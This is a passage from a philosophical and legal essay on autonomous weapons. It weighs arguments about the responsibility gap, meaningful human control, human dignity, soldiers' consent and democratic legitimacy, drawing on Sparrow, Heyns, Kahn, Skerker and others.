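An explanation may not satisfy the farmer's family. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it. He cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even when doing so left them worse off, and others in which they based the punishment more on the offender's guilt than on how well it would deter wrongdoing. He expects that as robots cause more harm, people will often want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, a mismatch he calls a retribution gap.

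Danaher thinks missing compensation is a much easier problem, because insurance funds or strict liability, which makes someone pay without proof of fault, can provide the money, but guilt cannot be reassigned in that way. He is writing about civilian robots and does not seek to ban them, but his worry about scapegoats applies at least as well to armies. After the Second World War, an American military commission condemned General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he had allegedly not known what they were doing. A government under pressure over a drone strike might similarly make a scapegoat of a junior officer.

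People may also blame the machine. In one study that Danaher describes, people assigned more responsibility to a delivery robot when it acted more independently, and less when it explained what it was doing. Neither behavior has much to do with guilt. A manufacturer could exploit this tendency by designing a machine that draws blame away from the company.

### What courts could do

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) explains that under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent them. Jenks and Roff note in *AI Enabled Weapons* (2022) that a court can convict the commander without evidence that he or she shared the subordinate's guilty state of mind. They expect autonomous weapons to force a change in the doctrine.

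Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic explained the difficulty of holding commanders responsible in *Mind the Gap* (2015). Command responsibility presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a drone cannot commit one because it has no criminal intent. Commanders also have a duty to punish offenders, but they cannot punish a drone. They might also have no warning of what the drone was about to do. A court could convict an officer who deliberately used the drone to kill civilians, but that is a crime with any weapon.

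Charging the officer directly for the farmer's death would be hard too. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under the statute, people generally intend a result only if they mean to cause it or know it will follow in the ordinary course of events. An officer who thought the drone would probably attack only rocket launchers meets neither condition. But the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, when it tried the general Stanislav Galić, accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians.

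This is more complicated when an officer orders many attacks. If each attack has a 1% chance of wrongly killing a civilian and the errors are independent, an officer who orders 1,000 attacks can be more than 99.99% sure that at least one will kill a civilian by mistake, without knowing which. That knowledge probably does not mean the officer has directed attacks against civilians. A general who sends thousands of soldiers into battle also knows that some civilians will be wrongly killed, and courts do not treat that knowledge as a crime.

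Human errors often go unpunished for the same reason. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that the attack on a hospital had been unintentional. Much of the gap that Human Rights Watch described therefore comes from how the law treats mistakes, whether people or machines make them. Autonomous weapons widen the gap by removing the person who fires, whose state of mind a court could examine.

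States are easier to hold responsible in principle. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a war responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and liable for compensation if it breaks the rules. A state would remain responsible even if its officer had left the choice to a drone. But victims can rarely enforce this themselves by suing. Human Rights Watch pointed out that in the United States the military and its contractors are immune from most such lawsuits, and a farmer's widow would struggle to bring a case in a foreign court at all. Human Rights Watch accepted that a scheme to compensate victims without proof of fault would help them, but said this would not replace holding a person accountable.

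Such schemes exist elsewhere. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. States could adopt the same rule for autonomous weapons without waiting for new technology.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want to prevent the responsibility gap by requiring meaningful human control, which means that people must understand, direct and answer for an attack, not merely approve it. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase to the debate in 2013. Supporters of meaningful human control have never fully agreed on what it requires. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, for instance, proposed in 2016 that a weapon should not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

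The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most detailed account in 2018. They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the weapon must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the officer would have held fire on seeing irrigation pipes, the drone must hold fire when pipes are there.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon must understand what it can do. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

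The drone that killed the farmer failed the tracking condition. Whether it met the tracing condition depends on whether its officer had studied its known errors and accepted the role, or had just pressed a button after a short briefing.

On this account, a human in the loop is neither necessary nor sufficient. A weapon that attacks on its own could in principle meet both conditions, and a person who approves attacks too quickly to judge them gives only formal approval. Sparrow raised part of this problem in 2007, when he asked whether a pilot could be responsible for an attack based on false information from an AI system. He also expected that the speed of battle and the risk of enemy jamming would lead armies to drop human approval altogether.

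Himmelreich observes that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven demand more of the weapon than he does, because they require it to respond to moral reasons, and that his own definition demands more of the commander. Their tracking condition therefore depends partly on the weapon's capability, so better machines could come closer to meeting it. Their tracing condition depends on training and on who has which job. More capable machines could even make this condition harder to meet, if the people in charge understand them less well.

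Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, suggests how commanders might take responsibility for weapons that act too fast for anyone to follow. She borrows from medicine, where patients can write down in advance which treatments they would accept if they became unable to decide. A commander would work through a weapon's possible decisions beforehand, in a simulation slowed to human speed, then write a directive stating what it may do. The farmer's widow would then have a named person and a written decision to challenge. But the directive could not cover every situation, and Devitt leaves open whether such weapons will be predictable enough.

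### Could new rules close the gap?

Sparrow's argument passes the perfect-machine test. A drone that makes fewer mistakes than the best soldier still makes some, and its greater accuracy does not make anyone responsible for them. This gap in responsibility would disappear only if the drone never killed anyone wrongly.

But fewer errors do make the argument harder to act on. In the hypothetical campaign from the last section, soldiers wrongly killed 20 people, while the drones, in an ordinary campaign, wrongly killed 5. Someone who rejects the drones because nobody could be held responsible must think that having someone to blame justifies 15 more wrongful deaths. Sparrow could answer that respect for the enemy should not be traded for fewer deaths. His other reason for the first premise, that armies behave worse when courts cannot prosecute anyone, can't support this answer because it concerns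 results, and the drones produce better ones.

Sparrow's argument could stop applying mainly through institutional changes. A state could require a named officer to authorise each deployment, keep records that investigators can inspect, make reckless use of an autonomous weapon a crime, and pay victims without requiring proof of fault. These rules could work with the drones armies already have. The argument would also stop applying if a machine could deserve punishment, but Sparrow thinks no such machine will ever exist.

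A person can be responsible under these rules without deserving blame. Paying compensation and giving an explanation do not require guilt. The US Army already tells its commanders that they are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do, and an officer who accepts a post on those terms has little reason to complain about having to explain a death or even about losing the post. Prison does require guilt, and agreeing in advance to take the punishment does not make an officer guilty if the officer checked everything a careful person would check. Sparrow foresaw this when he wrote that blaming the commander would protect the enemy's claim to justice only by risking an injustice to the commander.

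The strength of Sparrow's argument therefore depends on what its first premise requires. In one passage, he says that the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accept responsibility for their deaths, or be capable of being held responsible. An officer who signs for the drone, explains the farmer's death and faces the consequences could meet that requirement. If the premise instead requires someone who deserves punishment for every wrongful death, no rule can guarantee that, but wars between human soldiers do not meet that standard either.

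The rules would also have to work in practice. An article from Adam Mickiewicz University criticises philosophers for paying too little attention to how armies hold their members to account. Commanders at every level often have incentives that undermine accountability. An officer whose career depends on the drone programme may be slow to report that it killed a farmer, and the army holds the records that would settle the matter.

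## The 2013 United Nations report and the argument from dignity

Better accountability rules would give the farmer's widow someone to question, but they would not satisfy a critic who objects to how the drone picked its victims. That critic would object just as much on behalf of the three soldiers loading rockets. Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, put this objection to governments in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). The Human Rights Council debated the report on 30 May 2013, which was the first time states had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*.

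### What Heyns recommended

Heyns asked every state to stop testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using the weapons until governments had agreed on rules for them. He also wanted a panel of experts, in fields from robotics to ethics, to report within a year.

Much of Heyns's report concerns how well robots would perform, and he accepted points from both Arkin's side and the critics. He agreed that robots would not kill out of panic or revenge, but also that they would struggle to read people's intentions. He concluded that they might obey the laws of war in some settings, such as a traditional battlefield where they only returned fire. They might not obey them in others, such as where a civilian carrying a large piece of metal looks much like a fighter in plain clothes.

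Heyns then argued that even if robots could obey the law and saved lives on average, it might still be "inherently wrong" to let them decide whom to kill. If so, no level of technical competence could justify using them. His main reason was that a human being has to make the decision and take responsibility for each death. Handing the decision to a machine, he argued, removes the moment when a person might hesitate and gives the power of life and death to things that "lack morality and mortality". He observed that people let machines call the lines in sport but do not let them decide court cases.

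Heyns's recommendations fit the doubts about performance better than they fit the argument from dignity. He proposed a moratorium that would last until states agreed on rules, regardless of what machines could do by then. This implies that some rules might permit the weapons. He also put the burden on anyone who wanted to use them to justify each particular use, which nobody could do if it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill. But combining the two arguments had a practical advantage, because governments that worried only about mistakes and governments that thought no machine should ever make the choice could both support the moratorium.

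In later articles, Heyns developed the objection into an argument about human dignity and called such killing "death by algorithm". Other authors have used the word "dignity" for several different arguments, so a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

### The victim as an object

Immanuel Kant held that human beings have a worth beyond any price because they can govern themselves by moral principles, and his followers conclude that nobody may treat a person as a mere thing. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn applied this to weapons in 2013, in a passage that Ariadna Pop, a philosopher and Swiss diplomat, quotes in a 2018 post on a blog of the ICRC. Machines sometimes kill people by accident, they say, but programming a robot to kill someone treats a rational being as an object. Their argument runs roughly like this:

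1. It is wrong to treat a human being as a mere object, even in war.
2. A machine registers its target only as sensor readings, and cannot recognise a person whose life has value.
3. So letting a machine choose whom to kill treats that person as a mere object, however accurate the machine is.

The drone over the road did not register the three soldiers at all. It registered a truck of the right shape.

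Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion from law as well as morality. He argues that the rules on distinction and proportionality implicitly require human judgement. He has also written that people can appreciate what a life is worth because they have suffered loss and are mortal themselves. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) extends the complaint to the weapon's developers, who reduce future targets to data points long before any attack. When the attack comes, nobody considers the particular person. The organisation says this objection would hold even if the weapon never made an error, and it wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

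One difficulty is that a drone has no attitude towards anyone, so it cannot hold a person in contempt. The commander can, but he may fully recognise the enemy soldiers' humanity and may have chosen the drone to spare bystanders. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* avoids this difficulty by arguing that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it also seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. The fault then lies with whoever hands over the decision. Even this version needs a limit, because hospitals use software to rank patients waiting for donated organs, and few people think this treats the patients as things. A defender could limit the argument to intentional killing, but would then have to explain why handing over a decision degrades people only in that case.

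The argument from dignity would still apply to a perfectly accurate machine, since a machine can become more accurate without recognising anyone as a person. What would make the argument stop applying depends on why machines are supposed to be incapable of that recognition. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising Asaro's view, says that machines *currently* cannot appreciate the value of a human being, which suggests that later ones might. Human Rights Watch rules this out, because it traces the problem to the fact that machines are not alive.

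### The missing relation of respect

Sparrow, whose argument about responsibility dates from 2007, took up dignity in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever one person intentionally does to another, even in war, must be aimed at the other as a subject. The victim should be able to recognise himself as the one the act is aimed at. Applied to autonomous weapons, the argument is:

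1. Whoever intentionally kills a person in war must respond to that person as a human being, which includes considering whether he has a right not to be attacked.
2. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody does this.
3. So the attack fails to respect the person it kills, even if he is a lawful target.

Sparrow raises the main objection himself. The drone may be just the commander's tool, in which case the relation holds between the commander and the people he intends to kill. He doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates. A soldier who lays a mine can't know who its victim will be, because that hasn't yet been settled. If respect is possible in those cases, it is hard to see why an autonomous weapon should make it impossible. Sparrow answers only that the more freely a weapon chooses, the harder it is to see its choices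 as the commander's own.

He therefore relies instead on convention. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime, although the dead feel nothing, because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. People's views partly determine what counts as mutilation. Sparrow argues that most people already feel that sending a robot to kill expresses a similar contempt, and that this shared feeling helps determine what respect requires. He concedes that this makes the case much weaker than critics of the weapons might like, but thinks it is still strong enough to justify a treaty.

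*Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), a reply in the same journal, calls the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Sparrow can partly answer this with the comparison to corpses, since convention can give similar acts opposite meanings. Burning a dead soldier's body, for example, can be a funeral or a desecration. But two armies may have different conventions, and Sparrow needs to say whose count. A convention can also rest on a factual belief. If people find autonomous weapons disrespectful mainly because they expect the weapons to kill the wrong people, the argument is capability-based.

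If the feeling does not depend on expected errors, this version passes the perfect-machine test. But it could stop holding without any change in machines or law, because people might get used to the weapons. An army could even cause this by using them often enough, and their use would then no longer be wrong on this argument. Sparrow can reply that the duty to respect an enemy's humanity hardly changes, even if ideas about what violates it do, but the case against autonomous weapons depends on those ideas.

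### Acting for the right reasons

Bradley Strawser, who had argued for a duty to use remotely piloted drones, was more critical of autonomous weapons. In a 2015 paper with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, he argued that even a machine whose choices matched or surpassed a good soldier's could not make them for the right reasons. They illustrated this with a racist soldier who joins a just war to kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He shoots only lawful targets, so nobody has grounds for complaint under the laws of war. But most people would think that something was wrong with his killings, and that an army should not want him.

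1. A decision to kill is morally sound only if the one who makes it does so for the right reasons, such as the need to stop an unjust attack.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So a machine's decision to kill is always morally deficient in at least one respect, even when it chooses the right target.

An opponent can point out that many human soldiers fail the same standard. Conscripts shoot because they are afraid, or because an officer is watching, and their motives are irrelevant under the laws of war. A defender can answer that a conscript is at least able to act for better reasons, and that an army can encourage him to. However, the racist soldier fails the standard along with the machine, and an army that had to choose between them might reasonably prefer the machine because it feels no hatred.

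The commander's reasons matter too. He may have released the drone to stop rocket attacks on a town, which is a good reason to destroy rocket launchers on that road. He has never seen the three soldiers, so his reason applies to them only as members of a group. That may be enough, because an artillery officer who shells a position often has no better reason for killing any particular person there. The argument is strongest against weapons that are given a broad goal and select their own targets, because the commander's reasons then have little bearing on what is attacked.

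More accurate machines would not weaken this version, so it passes the perfect-machine test. But its second premise is a claim about machine minds that could become false. If acting for a reason means only that moral considerations guide a choice in the right way, researchers might one day show that they guide a machine's choices in that way. If it requires conscious experience, or understanding what it is to die, there is no agreed test for whether a machine meets the requirement.

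This argument would expire for different reasons than a claim about accuracy would. Testers can count how many civilian trucks a drone attacks, but they can't learn from that record why it spared the others, and a drone with a flawless record might be acting for no reasons at all. Sparrow argues that a well-programmed machine could count as behaving ethically only if ethics were a matter of outward behaviour. He believes ethics also requires the wider moral and emotional responses that make murder a great evil to people. On that view, a century of progress in target recognition would not weaken the argument, but a discovery about machine consciousness might suddenly end it.

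If that happened, the objection would no longer apply to machines with the right kind of mind, but it would still apply to a drone that matches shapes to a profile, because the drone would act for no reasons. A machine with such a mind might also have moral claims of its own, which would raise Sparrow's earlier question of why anyone should send it to war in a soldier's place.

### Whether dignity is too vague

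The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher complains that critics of autonomous weapons use "dignity" to mean the whole of morality, or just to express revulsion. As Amanda Sharkey recounts, he wants to reserve the word for a short list of individual rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated and not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends. By this standard, soldiers have little basis for saying that the weapons violate their dignity, because they know what war involves. Civilians could dread the weapons so much that it violates their dignity, but missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread.

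Pop finds that no common meaning of "dignity" supports the conclusion. If dignity is the worth that comes from governing one's own life, killing people with any weapon violates it. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron instead treats dignity as a high rank, once reserved for nobles and now owed to everyone, and on this account it might be an insult to be killed by something of lower rank. Pop objects that people killed by bacteria would then suffer the same insult, but this overlooks the fact that nobody sends the bacteria. When Romans threw condemned prisoners to wild animals, the choice of killer was part of the degradation. Her other doubt, which is harder to answer, is why a machine with artificial intelligence must rank below a human being. The answer again depends on what such machines are like.

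Vagueness alone cannot disqualify an argument, though, because the laws of war contain many vague standards. Proportionality forbids "excessive" harm, and Heyns notes that lawyers interpret it through ideas such as common sense, good faith and the judgement of a reasonable commander. Nobody proposes to drop the rule because it is vague. Some acts, such as slavery and torture, also clearly violate dignity, just as some attacks are clearly disproportionate.

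The comparison is of limited help because dignity doesn't specify what to weigh. A commander who applies proportionality at least knows which two things to weigh against each other, and military lawyers have argued over many past attacks. Sharkey gives the example of KAIST, a South Korean university whose president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. She points out that nobody could tell what else the promise excluded. It might have covered all military research, or only weapons that break the law.

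Pop's more serious complaint is that critics skip the steps between the word "dignity" and their conclusion. They can answer this complaint by spelling out the steps, as in the numbered arguments above, which don't use the word, so that an opponent has a particular premise to reject.

Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons violate dignity in several senses, but that other weapons do too, and that opponents should not rely on dignity alone. Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, instead advise campaigners to put dignity first. Sharkey is most convinced by arguments about what machines cannot do. These are easier to state precisely, but they would fail if machines learned to do those things, while arguments from dignity might still hold.

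### Mines, missiles and cruel soldiers

Saxton, whose 2016 article Sharkey also discusses, objects that war in general compromises human dignity, because armies sacrifice people for military objectives. A soldier torn apart by shellfire, for example, hardly dies with dignity. Critics who oppose autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity therefore need to show that these weapons involve a wrong that other weapons do not.

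Defenders of the dignity argument can accept that autonomous weapons resemble landmines. Heyns, following Asaro, says that landmines were banned partly because they take life without any human decision at the time. Sparrow notes that the comparison may only make people more uneasy about mines. Cruise missiles are a harder case, because few people want to ban them. The best reply is that someone chose the building the missile hits and could have asked who was inside, while nobody chose the truck on the road as the drone's target. But this distinguishes the missile from the drone only if someone actually asked. An officer who fires at coordinates from a list without knowing why they are on it has given the victims no more thought than the drone's commander gave the soldiers.

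Others argue that the same missile causes the same injuries whether a helicopter crew or an autonomous drone fires it. Sparrow answers that a commander who releases such a drone is using the whole system to kill, not just the missile, so moral judgement should address the whole system, including how it selects people.

Cruel soldiers pose a different problem, because a soldier who enjoys killing shows the victim less respect than a machine, which feels no malice. Heyns replies that people are capable of depravity but can also rise above the minimum that the law requires. A machine calibrated never to fall below that minimum cannot rise above it, so replacing soldiers with such machines would remove the chance of mercy. Human Rights Watch adds that most people have a deep resistance to killing, which can save lives that the law would allow an army to take.

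If mercy matters because it saves lives, this reply is capability-based. An army could program its drones to hold fire in many situations where the law permits an attack, and the reply would no longer hold once the drones spared at least as many people as soldiers do. But mercy may matter because a person about to die should be able to appeal to another human being, and better programming would not make that possible. This reason applies mainly to close-range fighting, however, since the victims of artillery cannot appeal to anyone either.

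### When the human-controlled weapon kills more civilians

Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, argues that dignity can count in favour of the weapons. He imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture an enemy position, and varies the choice in three ways:

- **Undisciplined soldiers:** the only available company would probably fail to spare civilians, but a very advanced machine would not. Kahn thinks that dignity permits using the machine.
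- **Abuses to prevent:** the choice is the same, but capturing the position would also stop the enemy from committing mass abuses against civilians. Kahn thinks that dignity now requires using the machine.
- **Disciplined soldiers:** a well-behaved company is also available, but the machine is even better at telling civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks that dignity still requires the machine unless some other reason outweighs this one.

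Kahn accepts that machine killing might express contempt. Nobody would mind if a university sent a robot to exterminate disease-carrying vermin in a derelict building, and sending one to kill soldiers seems to put them on the same level as the vermin. But he distinguishes basic dignity from less basic forms. Torture, rape and slavery violate basic dignity because they damage a person's ability to direct their own life. He counts failing to protect civilians as a violation of basic dignity, and contempt towards enemy soldiers as a violation of a less basic form. In his view, protecting basic dignity almost always comes first, so the officer should use the machine even if doing so insults the enemy.

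Kahn's argument depends mainly on the ranking, which he admits he states rather dogmatically. Someone who believes that a killing is legitimate only if a human decides on it will say that the soldiers are wrongly killed, not merely insulted, and that this is as basic a violation as any. A critic can also object to the case of the enemy's abuses, because a duty not to violate dignity differs from a duty to minimise violations by everyone. Most people who oppose torture would not torture one prisoner to stop the enemy from torturing two. This objection does not apply to the other two cases, in which the officer's own side would endanger the civilians.

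Sharkey offers the more practical reply that armies can give a machine's better information to human commanders. The machine could mark the people it classifies as civilians, and a person could still decide whether to attack. Where this works, nobody has to choose between dignity and accuracy. It fails where the enemy jams the radio link or an attack has to happen too quickly for a person to decide.

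Suppose such a case arises in a village, where an attack controlled by people would kill 12 civilians and one controlled by an autonomous weapon would kill 4. The argument from dignity does not require the army to choose the attack that kills 12, because the army could call off the attack altogether. But if artillery in the village is shelling a city, people will also die if the army calls off the attack.

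Sparrow objects to settling such cases by counting deaths. An army could not excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. People can obey the rules, so it is reasonable to demand that they always do. This is a good answer to Arkin's comparison with soldiers who commit crimes. It is less helpful in the village if the 12 would die as the expected and lawful side effect of a careful attack. The reply to Sparrow argues that if sending soldiers would be permissible, sending autonomous weapons that would kill fewer civilians is consistent with respect for human life. The eight people the machine would spare also have dignity, and it would be hard to tell them that this respect required the other weapon.

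A defender could answer that dignity outweighs a few additional deaths but not an unlimited number. On this view, the army should keep the decision in human hands if that leads to one additional death, but not if it leads to five hundred. This is more plausible than an absolute ban, but it makes the policy depend on how good the machines are, because the more accurate they become, the more additional deaths result from refusing to use them. The argument would still pass the perfect-machine test, since something would still be wrong with letting the machine choose, but other reasons would outweigh it. Anyone who defends a ban on these terms has to say roughly how many additional deaths they would accept to keep the decision in human hands. Heyns avoided the question by calling the objection "overriding", which commits anyone who agrees with him to accepting both the eight deaths and the five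 hundred.

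## What soldiers and citizens have consented to

The three soldiers loading rockets were lawful targets, and most soldiers accept that an enemy who kills them within the rules does them no wrong. Skerker and colleagues argued in 2020 that soldiers grant this permission to kill, and only to opponents capable of moral reasoning. If they are right, a soldier can resent being killed by an autonomous drone but not by a sniper, a difference that is hard to explain with arguments from dignity.

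Arguments about soldiers' consent build on the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same moral status if they follow the rules of fighting, even when only one side has a just cause. The philosopher Michael Walzer gave this doctrine its best-known defence. Jeff McMahan objects that someone defending his country against an unjust invasion has done nothing to lose his right to life. Barry and Christie's *The Moral Equality of Combatants* argues that the two sides sometimes have equal status, but not always.

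Skerker and colleagues want to explain why many people find killing by machine repugnant, rather than to convert sceptics. They think the doctrine shapes how soldiers see their profession. One of them, who has spent a career working with the US military, reports that its members overwhelmingly accept the doctrine for conventional enemies.

### How soldiers give permission

The argument begins with a duty to help protect other people's rights, which people mostly fulfil by supporting institutions such as the police. This includes giving up some claims against those institutions. A suspect cannot complain that a proper arrest violates his freedom, and a tourist owes foreign police the same cooperation. In war, soldiers on each side have a duty to defend their country, and neither side could do so if every attack on an enemy soldier wronged him. From there, the argument runs:

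1. Soldiers give up their right not to be targets of enemy soldiers, and gain permission to attack them in return.
2. Only someone who can bear moral duties can hold this permission.
3. A machine cannot bear moral duties, because it cannot understand what a life is worth.
4. An officer cannot pass the permission on to something that is unable to hold it.
5. So an officer who uses an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers wrongs them, even if they are lawful targets.

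The fourth step relies on everyday comparisons. A client who shows her accountant her financial records has not allowed him to send them to another firm, and an executive cannot hand a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. By the same reasoning, an army would wrong its enemies if it sent trained dogs or children to kill them.

The second step depends on the idea that someone with permission to act may choose not to. Skerker and colleagues describe a landlord who is entitled to evict a tenant for unpaid rent but waits because the tenant is seriously ill. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, find the same freedom in the laws of war, which permit soldiers to attack enemy soldiers but never require it. They cite George Orwell, who declined to shoot a half-dressed man running along a trench in Spain while holding up his trousers. A weapon that attacks everything matching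 its target profile operates as if the permission were an instruction.

Shany and Shereshevsky accept that this argument, like Heyns's appeal to mercy, would be weaker if machines also showed restraint, and that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh it. But they doubt that programmed restraint would fully replace human choice, because the program would still determine the outcome in advance.

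### Conscripts, volunteers and hypothetical consent

Skerker and colleagues set conscripts aside, which leaves out most of the soldiers who fought the two world wars. A man who joins the army because he would otherwise go to prison has not consented in the ordinary sense. In a book on military ethics, Skerker derives the moral equality of combatants from everyone's duty to support just institutions. That duty could bind conscripts just as tax law binds people who never agreed to it, but consent would then add little to the argument.

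Even volunteers do not expressly consent. Skerker and colleagues say only that soldiers "can be modeled as" giving up the right, because they take on a role whose rules benefit both armies by letting soldiers do their duty while sparing them needless suffering. If these benefits justify attributing consent to soldiers, it matters whether soldiers would also benefit from facing a more accurate weapon.

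Whether a soldier would rather face machines or people depends on what the machines are accurate at. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 soldiers in a force of 1,000 try to surrender and the rest keep fighting. Human enemies kill 20 of those surrendering and 90 of those fighting, or 110 in total. Machines recognise surrender better but also aim better, so they kill 5 and 180, or 185 in total. Heller, replying to critics in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), holds that a machine is permissible wherever it can obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers. These machines meet that standard, but a soldier who didn't know whether he would surrender would rather face people. If the machines killed only 90 of those who kept fighting, the total would fall to 95 and he would prefer the machines.

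A soldier would also have to consider his own army's weapons, and might accept facing the enemy's machines in exchange for having machines take his place at the front.

Wood argues in *The Problem with Killer Robots* that a machine that does not need to protect itself can move closer and take its time. If it is as capable as its supporters say, it should rarely need to kill anyone. Wood concludes that lethal versions would break the rule against unnecessary harm. Soldiers choosing the rules in advance might therefore accept machines that disable their enemies but reject machines that kill them.

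Skerker and colleagues would answer that these benefits are irrelevant, because giving a right to a machine makes no more sense than giving one to a toaster. But soldiers could instead give the permission to enemy officers, allowing them to use weapons that select their own targets. Similarly, when a patient in a medical trial lets a doctor use a random number generator to choose her treatment, she gives permission to the doctor, not to the generator.

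Skerker and colleagues reply that the officer would then no longer be the one doing the targeting. That may be true under the present understanding between soldiers, but it does not show that they could never agree to a different one. Two states could write different terms into a treaty, and later volunteers would join knowing them. The argument could therefore stop applying because the law changed, even if the machines stayed the same. To rule this out, a defender would have to say that nobody can give up the right on those terms, as many people say of the right not to be a slave, but then the objection would no longer be based on consent.

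### Missiles and moral understanding

An officer who fires a missile from a submarine never sees the people it kills either. Skerker and colleagues say he still makes the targeting decision and can grasp its seriousness because he knows an enemy missile could kill him and his fellow citizens. The commander who released the drone over the road knows this too, so the difference must be in who does the targeting.

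They discuss the dilemma this creates. A simple weapon is just a tool, and its commander does the targeting. A weapon sophisticated enough to follow the laws of war may be a moral agent, in which case soldiers could give it permission after all. They concede the point about simple weapons, so their objection does not cover the drone over the road or most of the autonomous weapons that armies already use.

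For sophisticated machines, they point out that soldiers break the rules for different reasons. A soldier may mistake a camera for a gun, react a moment too late, or know all the facts and still misjudge what matters morally. A machine that doesn't understand morality at all could still outperform soldiers by making fewer mistakes of perception and timing.

The objection therefore applies only to weapons that have taken over targeting from the commander but lack moral understanding. Nobody has shown how independent a weapon must be to fall into this range. In *Robots and Respect*, their 2016 reply to Sparrow, Purves and Jenkins had themselves denied that autonomous weapons differ morally from accepted ones. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a response to Heller, avoids the problem by arguing that a machine's use matters if it transforms the role of the people who decide, even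 if the machine does not decide as a person does.

The range ends where a machine can grasp the value of a life. Skerker and colleagues think people learn that value from valuing their own lives. In their view, a machine is therefore worse placed to grasp it than a sociopath, who at least values his own life.

Much of this depends on what the three philosophers can imagine. They find it "incredible" that a machine could value its own existence, partly because they doubt that it could feel anything. Their standard is also hard for people to meet. They remark that teenagers are often reckless because they think they are invincible, and armies recruit teenagers. They reply that the capacity for moral reasoning counts, whether or not a soldier exercises it. This reply covers callous soldiers but not sociopaths, whom they describe as lacking the capacity. If a sociopath and his comrade each shoot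 a lawful target, the argument seems to imply that only the comrade had permission, a distinction few soldiers would recognise.

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute essay makes a similar argument from reciprocity, but says it will always apply because machines and humans will remain unequal however much AI advances. It considers the objection that machines might reduce casualties by 10%, and replies that most unlawful deaths result from military strategy rather than rogue soldiers, so better strategy could save lives without machines. But an army could improve its strategy and use the machines as well.

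### Force in the citizens' name

A democratic state also kills in the name of its citizens. On one view, it may do so only if the people who decide on the killing answer to those citizens, for example because parliament can question a minister and voters can remove the government. A machine cannot be held to account in these ways, however accurate it is. This argument is legitimacy-based because it concerns rightful authority, and it would apply even if every enemy soldier had consented to the weapon.

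However, voters and parliaments do not choose individual targets now. They authorise a war or an armed force, ministers set limits, and officers act within them. If a minister has approved the drone and a general has approved its use on that road, people who answer to citizens have authorised the attack much as they authorise an artillery barrage.

The argument has more force against machines that could start a war. In *The Automation of Authority*, Phillips (2021) examines whether wars started by weapons without human oversight could meet the traditional conditions for a just war, which include being started by a legitimate authority. For example, a border system might respond to rocket fire within seconds by striking launch sites in the neighbouring country. Even if every strike were accurate and proportionate, the country using the system could be at war before anyone in its government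 knew. Similar worries support human control of nuclear launch.

Lucy Suchman's chapter in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) extends the idea of meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance. Democratic control would at least require legislators to know what the weapons can do and where the army uses them, and secrecy often prevents them from knowing this.

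A legislature could remove the objection to a particular use by debating it openly and passing a law, though a law that allowed machines to start hostilities anywhere would leave little for later parliaments to decide. The principle also raises questions about a company that limits an elected government's choices, as Anthropic did when it refused to supply fully autonomous weapons. It offers little guidance for a dictatorship, where the people who order attacks don't answer to citizens anyway.

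Citizens have another way to restrain their governments, because they and their children do the fighting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that when war requires human soldiers, the casualties create political barriers to it. A government with enough machines could depend much less on public support, even if every law about parliamentary approval stayed in place.

### Soldiers who can refuse

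The same dependence protects citizens from their own rulers. A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs people to arrest opponents and guard the capital, and those people may refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

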